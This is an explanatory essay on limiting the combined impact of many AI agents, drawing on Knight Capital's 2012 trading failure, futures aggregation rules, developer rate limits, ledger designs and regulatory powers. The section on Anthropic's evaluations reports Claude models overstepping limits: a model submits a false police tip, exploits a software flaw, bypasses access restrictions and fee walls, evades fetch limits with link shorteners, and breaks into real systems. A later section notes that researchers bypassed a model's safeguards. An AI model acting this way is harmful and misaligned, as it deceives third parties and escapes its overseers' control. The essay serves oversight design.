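Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a software fault on 1 August 2012. It had set limits, but they were not connected to the program that sent its orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

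In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. With no working counter, it kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not send this information to the router.

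The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order, which gives no exact count of the child orders, they led to over 4 million completed trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, in more than 397 million shares. (The SEC's press release (2013) gives the 4 million figure for orders instead of trades.) Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

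The unwanted trades collected in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfinished customer order. Knight had given this account a $2 million limit but had not tied it to any firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders. The unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If they had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

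Knight relied on people to watch a screen instead. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the 33 Account mixed trades from several sources. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

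At the same steady pace, an automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $7 million.

Knight did have controls that checked orders before they reached the router, but the 212 customer orders they checked were ordinary, so there was nothing to block. The check was needed after the router, because that was the last program that could turn one order into thousands. Similarly, an AI agent that turns one approved request into a thousand actions needs a check on the actions themselves, since approving the request does not limit them.

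The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year by then. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls met the rule, but its review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. On the morning of the failure, starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

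In the SEC's first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost from the failure.

Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some people traded at worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and others at better ones. A capital threshold would have reduced this disruption only indirectly, because it is based on the broker's exposure rather than the effect on other traders.

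### Adding together accounts that belong to one trader

The Market Access Rule applies to each broker separately, so a trader with accounts at five brokers can have five separate limits. Rules for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, address this more directly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets position limits, which cap how many contracts in certain commodities one person may hold, so opening more accounts does not raise the cap.

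The CFTC generally requires people to combine the positions in every account whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%. The requirement also covers positions held by people who act together under an agreement, even an unspoken one. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same tests of control and ownership on its futures exchanges.

Here is how this works for a trader with an invented limit of 1,000 contracts, assuming no exemption applies.

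| Account | Contracts | The trader's connection | Contracts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Owns the account and makes its trades | 600 |
| B | 300 | Owns none of it but makes its trades | 300 |
| C | 200 | Owns 10%, and someone else makes its trades | 200 |
| D | 400 | Owns 5%, and someone else makes its trades | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | | 1,100, over the limit |

All 200 contracts in account C count towards the trader's limit, even though the trader owns only 10% of the account. Anyone else who owns at least 10% of C must count the same contracts towards their own limit. This double counting makes the rule strict, though some firms can apply for exemptions. It also makes it hard to hide a large position by dividing ownership or control.

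A revised version of this rule, Regulation 150.4, took effect in February 2017 and added a test more relevant to many copies of one AI model. Daly and Preiserowicz's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* explains that a person may also have to add together positions because the trading is "substantially identical". Within months, the CFTC's *Release Number 7600-17* (2017) announced that staff had narrowed the circumstances in which they would enforce this test.

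These tests would probably miss a thousand unrelated customers who each use the same model to trade. The customers have no common owner and have not agreed to act together, even if one news report leads all their agents to buy the same contract. Their combined positions would count against one limit only if the model's developer controlled the trading in the legal sense, which is hard to show when each customer chooses their agent's goals and can switch it off.

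### AI trading agents reach retail brokers

AI agents began trading for ordinary investors in 2026. Robinhood opened share trading to customers' agents on 27 May, and several other brokers launched similar services that spring and summer. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Robinhood treats the agents as outside tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and its customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades.

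In a letter to the SEC's chairman on 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats asked how the agency would oversee these services. One of their concerns was that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades and amplify price swings. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) adds that they wanted to know whether existing securities laws are sufficient or Congress needs to act. The lawmakers asked for a reply by 31 July.

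As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have changed these rules to address AI agents. The Market Access Rule remains in force, and in 2025 the SEC sought to renew the rule's existing paperwork requirements. The main recent change to the futures rules relaxed them. CFTC staff had repeatedly promised, for limited periods, not to recommend enforcing some of the requirements to add accounts together. In 2025 they extended that promise until a future rule replaces it, as Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports.

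The Market Access Rule already covers AI agents' orders, because it applies to every order whether a person or a program creates it. A retail broker might not supervise its customers' agents, but whichever broker sends their orders to an exchange must still check them against a limit. When a retail broker reaches the exchange through a second firm, the second firm's customer is the retail broker, not the retail broker's own customers, according to the SEC's staff. Thousands of unrelated customers' agents could therefore share one limit that nobody designed for them. If the agents used it up after a piece of news, the second firm might also have to block orders from customers who trade for themselves, much as a burst of purchases blocked routine orders in the simulated purchasing fleet.

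The rule would not stop agents from moving a market together, because nobody has to add up orders across brokers. If 20 brokers each have room for $50 million of further orders, one news report could prompt their customers' agents to place $1 billion of orders for the same share.

### What AI agents could borrow from these rules

The Market Access Rule requires a check outside the trading program, immediately before an order leaves, where neither the program nor its owner can adjust it. This placement is the part of the rule that would transfer most easily to AI agents. A company could put the same kind of check between its agents and its email server or customer database. The company would also have to connect the limit to something that can refuse the action, as Knight's 33 Account shows.

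Agents could be assigned to a shared budget as the futures rules suggest, by counting together every agent that one person owns or controls. This would prevent someone from getting a larger allowance by starting more agents. It would work best with records that tie each agent to a person. Brokers have such records because they investigate customers before setting their limits, but an agent on the open internet may have none. Agents that belong to separate customers but use the same model would still need another kind of limit.

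The unit of account is harder to transfer. A broker can add an order for airline shares to one for bank shares because both are priced in dollars. Even then, $150,000 of orders can move a small company's share price far more than a large company's, and the SEC tells brokers to set separate limits by sector or security where appropriate. Many side effects of AI agents have no market price, and no one can reverse them by trading, whereas Knight could sell its unwanted shares, though at a large loss.

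A program's stock orders also have to go through one of a small number of brokers with access to the exchange, so the SEC knows which firms must run the check. By contrast, an AI agent with an email account, a web browser and a payment card can affect the world in three ways, and different companies may operate each one. Finance has a smaller version of this problem, because the Market Access Rule requires a broker to count only securities orders sent to exchanges and similar trading systems. A customer's trades in futures or swaps do not use up any of a $5 million limit, for example.

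## Caps that a developer sets across all running copies of a model

An AI agent's emails, web requests and payments may pass through three different companies, but they often begin in the same place. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Each step of an agent that uses such a model works roughly like this:

1. The customer's program sends the model the task and the results of earlier steps.
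2. The model replies with a tool call, a short instruction such as "send this email to this address".
3. The developer's server passes the tool call to the customer's program.
4. The program sends the email and reports the result.

At step 3 the developer can count or refuse the tool call, whichever tool it is for. The developer can also add up tool calls across customers. Suppose a news story leads agents at 1,000 companies to email 50 complaints each to the same small business. Each company sees only its own 50 emails, but the developer could see all 50,000. Copies of one model are prone to such bursts because they tend to react alike, as the AgentDojo runs suggested.

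However, the developer cannot see everything that happens at step 4. One tool call may start a script that sends a thousand emails, and the developer would count it as one action. Knight Capital had the same problem, because the checks that worked came before the router that multiplied its orders. A developer could count a tool call that runs a script as several actions, but it would have to guess how much each script will do.

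### Existing limits count usage

Developers already meter their customers' requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, part of its documentation for companies that build on its Claude models, describes a monthly spending cap and limits on requests and tokens (words or parts of words) per minute. These limits apply to a whole customer organisation, however many agents it runs. The organisation can also set limits for its workspaces (divisions of its account). Workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit because that limit still applies, much like the nested accounts in the purchasing ledger.

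OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, in which OpenAI sets limits for each organisation and project, and some models share one limit. Customers can also set their own hard spending limits, but OpenAI warns that changes to these can take time to apply. A company that lowered its limit in an emergency might have to wait before the new limit stopped its agents.

Other controls divide up spending within one company. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway, a program that checks each request on its way to the model. The gateway gives each programmer a separate allowance, shared by all the agents that programmer runs through it. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* covers Claude Tag, a service that lets people work with Claude in the workplace chat program Slack. All of Claude's work in a company's channels draws on one balance.

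| Limit | Whose use it adds together | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rate limits | One organisation | Requests and tokens per minute |
| Anthropic, spending cap | One organisation | Dollars per month |
| OpenAI, hard spending limits | One organisation or project | Dollars per month |
| Anthropic, gateway | One programmer | Dollars per day, week or month |
| Anthropic, Claude Tag | One organisation's channels | Dollars per month |

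Each of these limits covers at most one customer organisation, and none of them measures impact. A command that deletes a customer database may take 20 tokens, while a harmless report takes 20,000. A token limit may not even count all the text a model handles. Anthropic's input limit excludes most text that its servers have stored from earlier requests, so if 80% of the input is stored text, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute lets through 10 million.

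The highest standard limit for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, is 13,000 requests a minute, or 780,000 an hour. At that rate, the limit on output leaves about 150 tokens for each reply, enough for a short email. One customer's agents could therefore send hundreds of thousands of emails an hour without exceeding a rate limit, if the customer could pay for them.

The gateway also starts blocking a programmer's requests only after their spending has passed the cap. The excess is probably small, and paying for one extra request is acceptable. The same approach would fail for an impact budget if the request that exceeded the limit deleted a database.

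Both developers also tend to raise a customer's limits as the customer uses more. OpenAI, for example, automatically moves organisations to higher tiers as their spending increases. This suits limits meant to share out computing capacity and prevent surprise bills. But an impact budget that grew because agents had used it would soon stop limiting their impact.

### Anthropic turns off live internet access

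In October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for every copy of its models in all its internal evaluations, the tests it runs on its own models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch the kinds of behaviour that led to the decision.

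The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone.

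| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic announces the suspension | 83 |

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the police website's records and never reached investigators. But the model could have sent many more in 72 days.

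Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

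Anthropic had already had trouble finding more serious incidents in its records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The fourth, a break-in from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and Anthropic came across only in August.

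Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search like this can show what went wrong, but it can't enforce a budget because it happens after the model has acted.

A cap on the number of actions, such as 100,000 an hour, would not have prevented these incidents either. The false tip consisted of one form, and Anthropic notes that each of the four break-ins involved a single copy of Claude.

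The suspension instead sets the allowance for live internet access to zero, so nobody has to count actions or divide up an allowance, and the restriction is the same for ten copies or ten million. Harmless tests on live websites have to stop too. Anthropic could accept this because it ran all the affected tests itself. The restriction does not cover customers' agents, and a similar ban on those would interrupt the work of every business that relies on them.

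Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower control that the company has also built. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This control probably would not have covered the false tip, since that model was supposed to be using live webpages. But a developer-level cap could intercept actions at the same point, with a count shared across copies added to the check.

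### A cap of 100,000 actions an hour

Suppose a developer has a million copies of its model running and wants to limit them to a combined total of 100,000 consequential actions an hour. These include payments, deletions, form submissions and messages to outsiders.

If a developer caps a million copies at a combined 100,000 actions an hour, equal quotas would give each copy a tenth of an action an hour. If the developer rounds this up to one, the copies can take a million actions an hour, ten times the cap. If it rounds down to zero, they can't take any. It could instead allow each copy one action every ten hours, which averages 100,000 an hour, but a shared trigger could lead all the copies to act in the same hour. Assigning each copy a particular hour would keep the total within the cap, but an agent with an urgent payment might have to wait nine hours for its turn.

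A central ledger avoids these problems, and even at full use it would need to handle only about 28 actions a second. But if a region lost its connection to the ledger, all the copies there would stop.

To reduce this risk, the developer can hand out the allowance in blocks. With 20 regional servers, for example, each server takes a block of 500 actions from the central ledger, approves actions until the block is used up, and then takes another. The ledger deducts the whole block before the server can use any of it, so the servers can never approve more than 100,000 actions in total. If the actions are spread evenly, a block lasts a region six minutes, which is long enough to cover a brief loss of connection.

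The disadvantage is that a quiet region may hold allowance that a busy one needs. With 20 servers and blocks of 500 actions, at most 20 × 500 = 10,000 actions can go unused this way.

| Block size | Blocks the ledger hands out at full use | Most that can sit unused on the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 an hour | 1,000 |
| 500 | 200 an hour | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 an hour | 100,000 |

Small blocks waste less but require more messages and run out sooner if the connection fails. With blocks of 5,000, the servers could empty the ledger by taking one each, which would in effect give each region a fixed quota.

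A simpler design lets every server approve actions freely and combines their counts once a minute. This fails during a burst. If the combined count is 99,999, every server can still approve actions because the count is below the cap. If a shared trigger then makes 5% of the copies act within the next minute, they add 50,000 actions and the total reaches 149,999. The developer could stop approving actions once the combined count reached 50,000, but that would leave half the allowance unused in a normal hour, and a larger burst would still exceed the cap.

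### Bursts around the hour

Even an exact hourly count leaves a gap when it resets. The copies could take 100,000 actions just before eleven o'clock and another 100,000 just after. Anthropic's rate limits avoid a fixed reset by using a token bucket, an allowance that refills continuously up to a maximum. (These tokens are units of allowance, not pieces of text.)

The same method can control a cap on actions. Let b be the most the central bucket can hold, r the amount it gains per hour, and h the most that the regional servers can hold in unused blocks. In any period of t hours, the copies can take at most

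h + b + rt

actions. With 20 blocks of 500, h is 10,000. If b is also 10,000 and r is 80,000, the most they can take in any hour is 10,000 + 10,000 + 80,000 = 100,000, whenever the hour starts. A shared trigger could set off 20,000 actions at once, and after that the copies could take about 22 a second.

This lowers the steady rate from 100,000 an hour to 80,000, but it gives the developer more time to react to a burst. Continuous refilling also means that the allowance doesn't return to every blocked agent at the same moment. With a reset on the hour, thousands of agents might all try again at eleven o'clock.

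### One customer can use up the allowance

A shared allowance lets one customer's agents block everyone else's by using it up. The busy Haiku customer above could use all 100,000 actions in less than eight minutes if every request led to an action. The customer might do this by accident, or an attacker might do it to stop a competitor's agents from working.

Limits for each customer reduce this risk. If no customer can use more than 1% of the allowance, at least 100 customers are needed to exhaust it. Anthropic suggests similar limits for workspaces within an organisation. In its example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

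An attacker could still open 100 accounts. Anthropic may start new organisations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and a developer could similarly set lower action caps for new accounts. It could also treat accounts with the same owner as one customer, as the futures rules do.

A 1% limit would be hard on a large customer, though, because a company with 50,000 copies would have only 1,000 actions an hour to share among them. If the developer raised the limit for larger customers, it would take fewer of them to use up the common allowance.

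Upper limits also don't ensure a minimum for anyone. Anthropic says that its rate limits are maximums and do not guarantee capacity. To protect small customers, a developer could reserve a few actions for each customer. With 20,000 customers, reserving two actions each would take 40,000 out of the common allowance, and many would go unused. A hospital might need far more than two in an emergency, so the developer would still have to decide whose actions should come first.

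### Counting without keeping the content

A developer that counts payments and emails has to look at what customers' agents are doing. Customers may reasonably object, especially if the agents handle medical records or legal advice.

The count requires very little information. A classifier on the regional server could label a tool call as a payment, deduct it from the block and pass on only the number of payments, without storing the recipient or the amount. The developer's servers already process the text of each tool call, because the model produces it there. Classifying the call is an additional use of that text but doesn't require another copy.

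Investigating a burst is more intrusive. If agents send 50,000 emails in a minute, someone may have to read some of them to find out whether the agents are warning people about a flood or spreading a scam. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts drew on material such as evaluations, training environments and the work of its own security team. A similar search through customers' conversations would raise much harder privacy questions.

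A cap can block a burst of actions even when nobody knows the reason for it. This protects privacy better than reading every message, but it would stop flood warnings as well as scams. The developer could reduce this problem by letting customers register urgent kinds of work in advance, though dishonest customers would have a reason to register their work as urgent too.

### Downloaded models and rival developers

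The cap works only while the model's tool calls pass through the developer's server before reaching the customer's program. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The copy's tool calls go straight to the user's program, so the developer cannot count or refuse them. The developer could publish a counter with the model, but users could remove it.

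A strict cap might push people towards downloaded models. Suppose hosted agents try to take 300,000 actions in an hour and the cap blocks 200,000 of them. If users move a quarter of the blocked actions to downloaded models, the real total is 150,000, but the developer's ledger lists only 100,000. A developer relying on the ledger would think the cap had cut the total by two-thirds, when it had cut it by half.

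Some of these copies run on the servers of companies that host open models for others, and those companies could set their own caps. For the rest, the organisations that receive the actions are better placed to limit them. An email provider can limit how many messages it accepts, and a bank can limit payments, whichever model sends them. A spam filter that catches a false police tip from Claude can catch the same tip from a downloaded model. But each organisation sees only its own part of the total, just as each broker sees only its own customers' orders.

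A developer's cap also doesn't count the actions of other developers' models. If five developers each set a cap of 100,000 actions an hour, their models can take 500,000 in total while each developer stays within its cap. Separate caps might be enough if different models reacted to different events, but the trading study by Ross and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do.

The developers could split a total of 100,000 equally, with 20,000 each. A developer whose model ran most of the agents would then reach its limit while smaller rivals left theirs unused. Lending unused allowance would help, but the developers would have to reveal how much their customers' agents were doing, which they may regard as a trade secret. If only one developer adopted a cap, it would also risk losing customers to its rivals.

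## Who would set, hold and refill a shared budget

Rival developers that wanted to share one cap would have to agree on who sets the total, who keeps the account and who may add to it when it runs out. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) assigns most of these jobs for a group of military drones, where the chain of command is clear.

### Eight drones with 25 units between them

Sahoo's budget limits actions that are hard to undo. Each action has a score from 0 to 1. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The agent adds up its scores, and when the total reaches its budget, it must pause until a person authorises more. It must also show its operator its planned actions and how much budget they would use, so the operator can step in before the budget runs out.

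A second budget covers the whole group. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones at a contested river crossing each have a budget of 5.0, but the group budget is only 25.0. Since the individual budgets add up to 40, the group can run out while every drone is still within its own limit. If the drones use the budget evenly, it runs out when each has used 3.125. If five drones use their full 5.0, the other three can't take any irreversible actions, even though they have used none of their own budgets.

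Sahoo gives no rule for which drone must stop at that point. Pausing all eight is the cautious choice, but a few busy drones could then ground the rest. The group could instead refuse only actions that score above 0, which would let every drone keep watching the river but favour the drones that happened to act first. The commander could also choose, if there was time during the mission.

The pause comes after the action that reaches the limit, so a drone at 4.9 can take an action that scores 1 and end up at 5.9. If all eight drones took such an action when the group's total was 24.9, the total would reach 32.9. A ledger that checked each action before the drone took it would prevent this.

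The scale also gives the most serious actions too little weight. A drone could transmit five weapon authorisations before it had to pause, and each would use only twice as much budget as an action that scored 0.5. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration against real data.

### The people who score actions and the people who approve them

| Who | Job |
|---|---|
| Developers | Classify the actions and build the accounting into the agents |
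| Procurement agencies, which buy the drones | Verify that the scores are accurate and that agents cannot bypass the budget |
| Commanders | Set the individual and group budgets for each mission, and approve refills |
| National regulators | Set minimum standards for how developers score actions |

This division prevents a commander in a hurry from lowering an action's score, which would weaken the limit without changing the budget. But the commander both sets and refills the budget, and also wants the mission to succeed. Sahoo puts no limit on the number of refills. If the commander adds another 5.0 every time a drone requests a refill, the budget pauses the drone but doesn't limit its total impact.

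The drone mission is an illustration with invented figures, and the drones never reach their limit. After 28 minutes, 71% of the budget remains. By minute 45, at least 86% must remain, because Sahoo's overall score for human control is 0.86 and that score is the lowest of six measures, including the share of budget left. The share could rise only if someone refilled or enlarged the budget. Sahoo describes no such decision, and the rise may be a mistake in the example. In a real mission, an unrecorded refill would make the limit ineffective.

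A drone used part of the budget because it kept watching a false target planted by an adversary. An adversary could use the same trick to drain the budget and ground the drones. Sahoo calls attacks on the controls themselves "denial-of-governance".

### Who may approve a refill

A budget that refills automatically doesn't need anyone to make a decision, but it refills even after a day when something went badly wrong. Having a person approve refills avoids that, but the limit is then only as strict as the approver. In the simulated purchasing fleet, approving refills at a limited pace kept most later orders moving, but an approver who accepted every request would have removed the limit.

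Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would give the decision to the people an agent affects, including those it harms. Their mechanism controls the computing power available to one agent:

1. In each period, verified people contribute a special currency either for or against letting the agent run.
2. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum.
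3. If support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a fixed amount of computing power.
4. The licence expires at the end of the period, and the agent stops unless people renew it.

The square roots give more weight to the number of people than to how much each contributes. Five supporters who give 4 each have a combined weight of (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 has a weight of 36 and loses, despite giving more than all five supporters together. If a second objector also gives 36, the opposition's weight rises to (6 + 6)² = 144 and the agent stops.

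This gives harmed people a direct say, which Sahoo's scheme does not. But someone the agent harms badly can still lose to five people who find it mildly useful. The agent might also try to win over the people who vote on it. Chandra and colleagues consider this the central unsolved problem, and they exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from the mechanism.

The part of the design most useful for a shared impact budget is its safety ceiling. Outside evaluators certify the maximum computing power the agent may have, and no amount of support can raise that limit. A drone commander could similarly approve refills during a mission, but only up to a total set by someone outside the mission.

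### Five possible holders for a budget that spans companies

A commander can give orders to all eight drones, but nobody has that kind of authority over agents that belong to different companies. The table compares five possible budget holders.

| Holder | Sees all the charges? | Can refuse before the act? | Gains from a looser limit? | Answers to the people harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, the company that runs the agents | Only its own agents' | Yes | Yes, its agents get more done | Mainly to its own customers |
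| Developer of the model | Only those of its hosted models | Yes, for hosted copies | Yes, it sells usage | Mainly to its own customers |
| Service acted upon, such as a bank | All that reach it, from any model | Yes | Yes, if it earns money from the traffic | To its own users |
| Industry body | What its members report | Only if members let it | Its members do | To its members |
| Government | What the law makes companies report | Only through companies or its own services | Less directly | Through courts and elections, within its borders |

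A deployer can refuse any of its own agents' actions, but it sees little of what other organisations' agents do. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs and monitoring stay within that organisation. Once an agent has made a binding commitment to another company, the deployer can't cancel the commitment without the other company's cooperation, a contract or a court. The check therefore has to happen before the action reaches another organisation.

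A developer can't count what downloaded copies or rival models do, and it may not know what a tool call will do. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing, grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those for operating a web browser, drove the growth. A developer that counts an agent's mouse clicks may not know which click sends a payment, but the bank that receives the payment can see it.

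The service that agents act on is the best holder of a shared budget for harm that happens in one place. A police department can limit how many tips it accepts per hour, no matter who or what sends them, and it has a reason to keep the limit strict because false tips waste its time. A shop has an incentive to set a loose limit if agents mostly come to buy things.

Services are less useful when harm builds up across many of them. Stein warns of "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money at the same time. Each of 20 banks might see withdrawals it could handle while the banking system as a whole ran short of cash.

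An industry body could add up the banks' figures, but it could enforce a limit only if its members gave it the power to do so. Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails, because a company whose agents hold back soon loses out to companies whose agents don't. They cite simulations in which language models shared a resource such as a fishery. Under neutral instructions, the models used it up quickly in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated breaches.

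Members would still set their own limit, and people outside the industry might bear most of the harm. Members would also have a reason to underreport their charges. *The Irreversibility Budget* avoids this problem within one company by having a trusted program calculate the charges. Between companies, the receiving service could report the charge, because it doesn't spend the allowance.

Governments are the only candidates that can compel every company in a market to take part, but they see very little of what agents do. Stein's method was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities that tracked tools for financial transactions. The method relies on download counts, which are enough to spot a trend but don't show whether an agent ever uses a tool, so they can't be used to keep an account of agents' actions.

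Where most actions pass through a few known firms, a government can require those firms to keep the account instead of keeping it itself, as the United States did with stockbrokers.

### The US order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

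The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many weaker models could find the same flaws.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The government imposes the controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
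| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for a small group of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Re-authorisation came in stages. Those cleared on 26 June were cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to warn it quickly about misuse. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter that ended the controls, under which exporting the models no longer required a licence.

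No published rule had specified what would end Anthropic's access to the market or what would restore it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said the government's already poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether safety was the motive. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

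The law remains unclear. An executive order signed ten days before the withdrawal says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of AI models, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. In August, the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether a government applies an unpublished rule evenly, and the same would be true of a secret impact budget.

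### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has a more formal process. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). These models can do many kinds of task, and they include the ones that power most AI agents.

*Article 92* of the Act lets the European Commission test a model through its programming interface or source code and appoint outside experts to help. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model. If the developer ignores such a request, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must let the developer respond to its preliminary findings before imposing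 a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December it had only asked the two companies for information about agents that escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Formal investigations could open in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

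The AI Office may also be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Withdrawing a model does not limit the total

Suppose the agents built on each of five models take 30,000 consequential actions an hour, for a total of 150,000, when at most 100,000 would be safe. A regulator that examined each model separately might find nothing wrong, because none exceeds 100,000 on its own.

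| Response | Actions an hour if users don't switch models | If users switch to the remaining models |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw one model | 120,000 | 150,000 |
| Withdraw two models | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| Meter all five together | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A meter would block 50,000 actions in that hour and leave all five models running. Withdrawal is better suited to a model that is dangerous even when only one person uses it. It doesn't require counting actions, but it also stops every harmless use.

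Existing law follows the withdrawal approach. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act assumes a model has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks after release, while regulators monitor it only intermittently. An evaluation can show that a model can attack computer systems, but it can't predict a burst of ordinary actions, because that depends on how many copies are running and what news reaches them. A burst may also end within minutes, before a regulator can respond.

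Article 93 is probably the nearest existing route to a compulsory meter. If a developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A cap across all running copies could perhaps count as such a commitment, though each cap would cover only one developer.

### One central account

Heng's advice is to "name an owner for every constraint that spans agents". A single owner with one ledger prevents double spending, because two companies can't both claim the last of the allowance. It can also prevent the same action from being charged more than once. When an agent makes a payment, the deployer, the developer and the bank might each report it. If all three reports counted, a budget of 100,000 payments would run out after about 33,000 actual payments. If each company assumed that another had reported the payment, nobody would count it. One ledger with a single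 reference number for each action avoids both errors.

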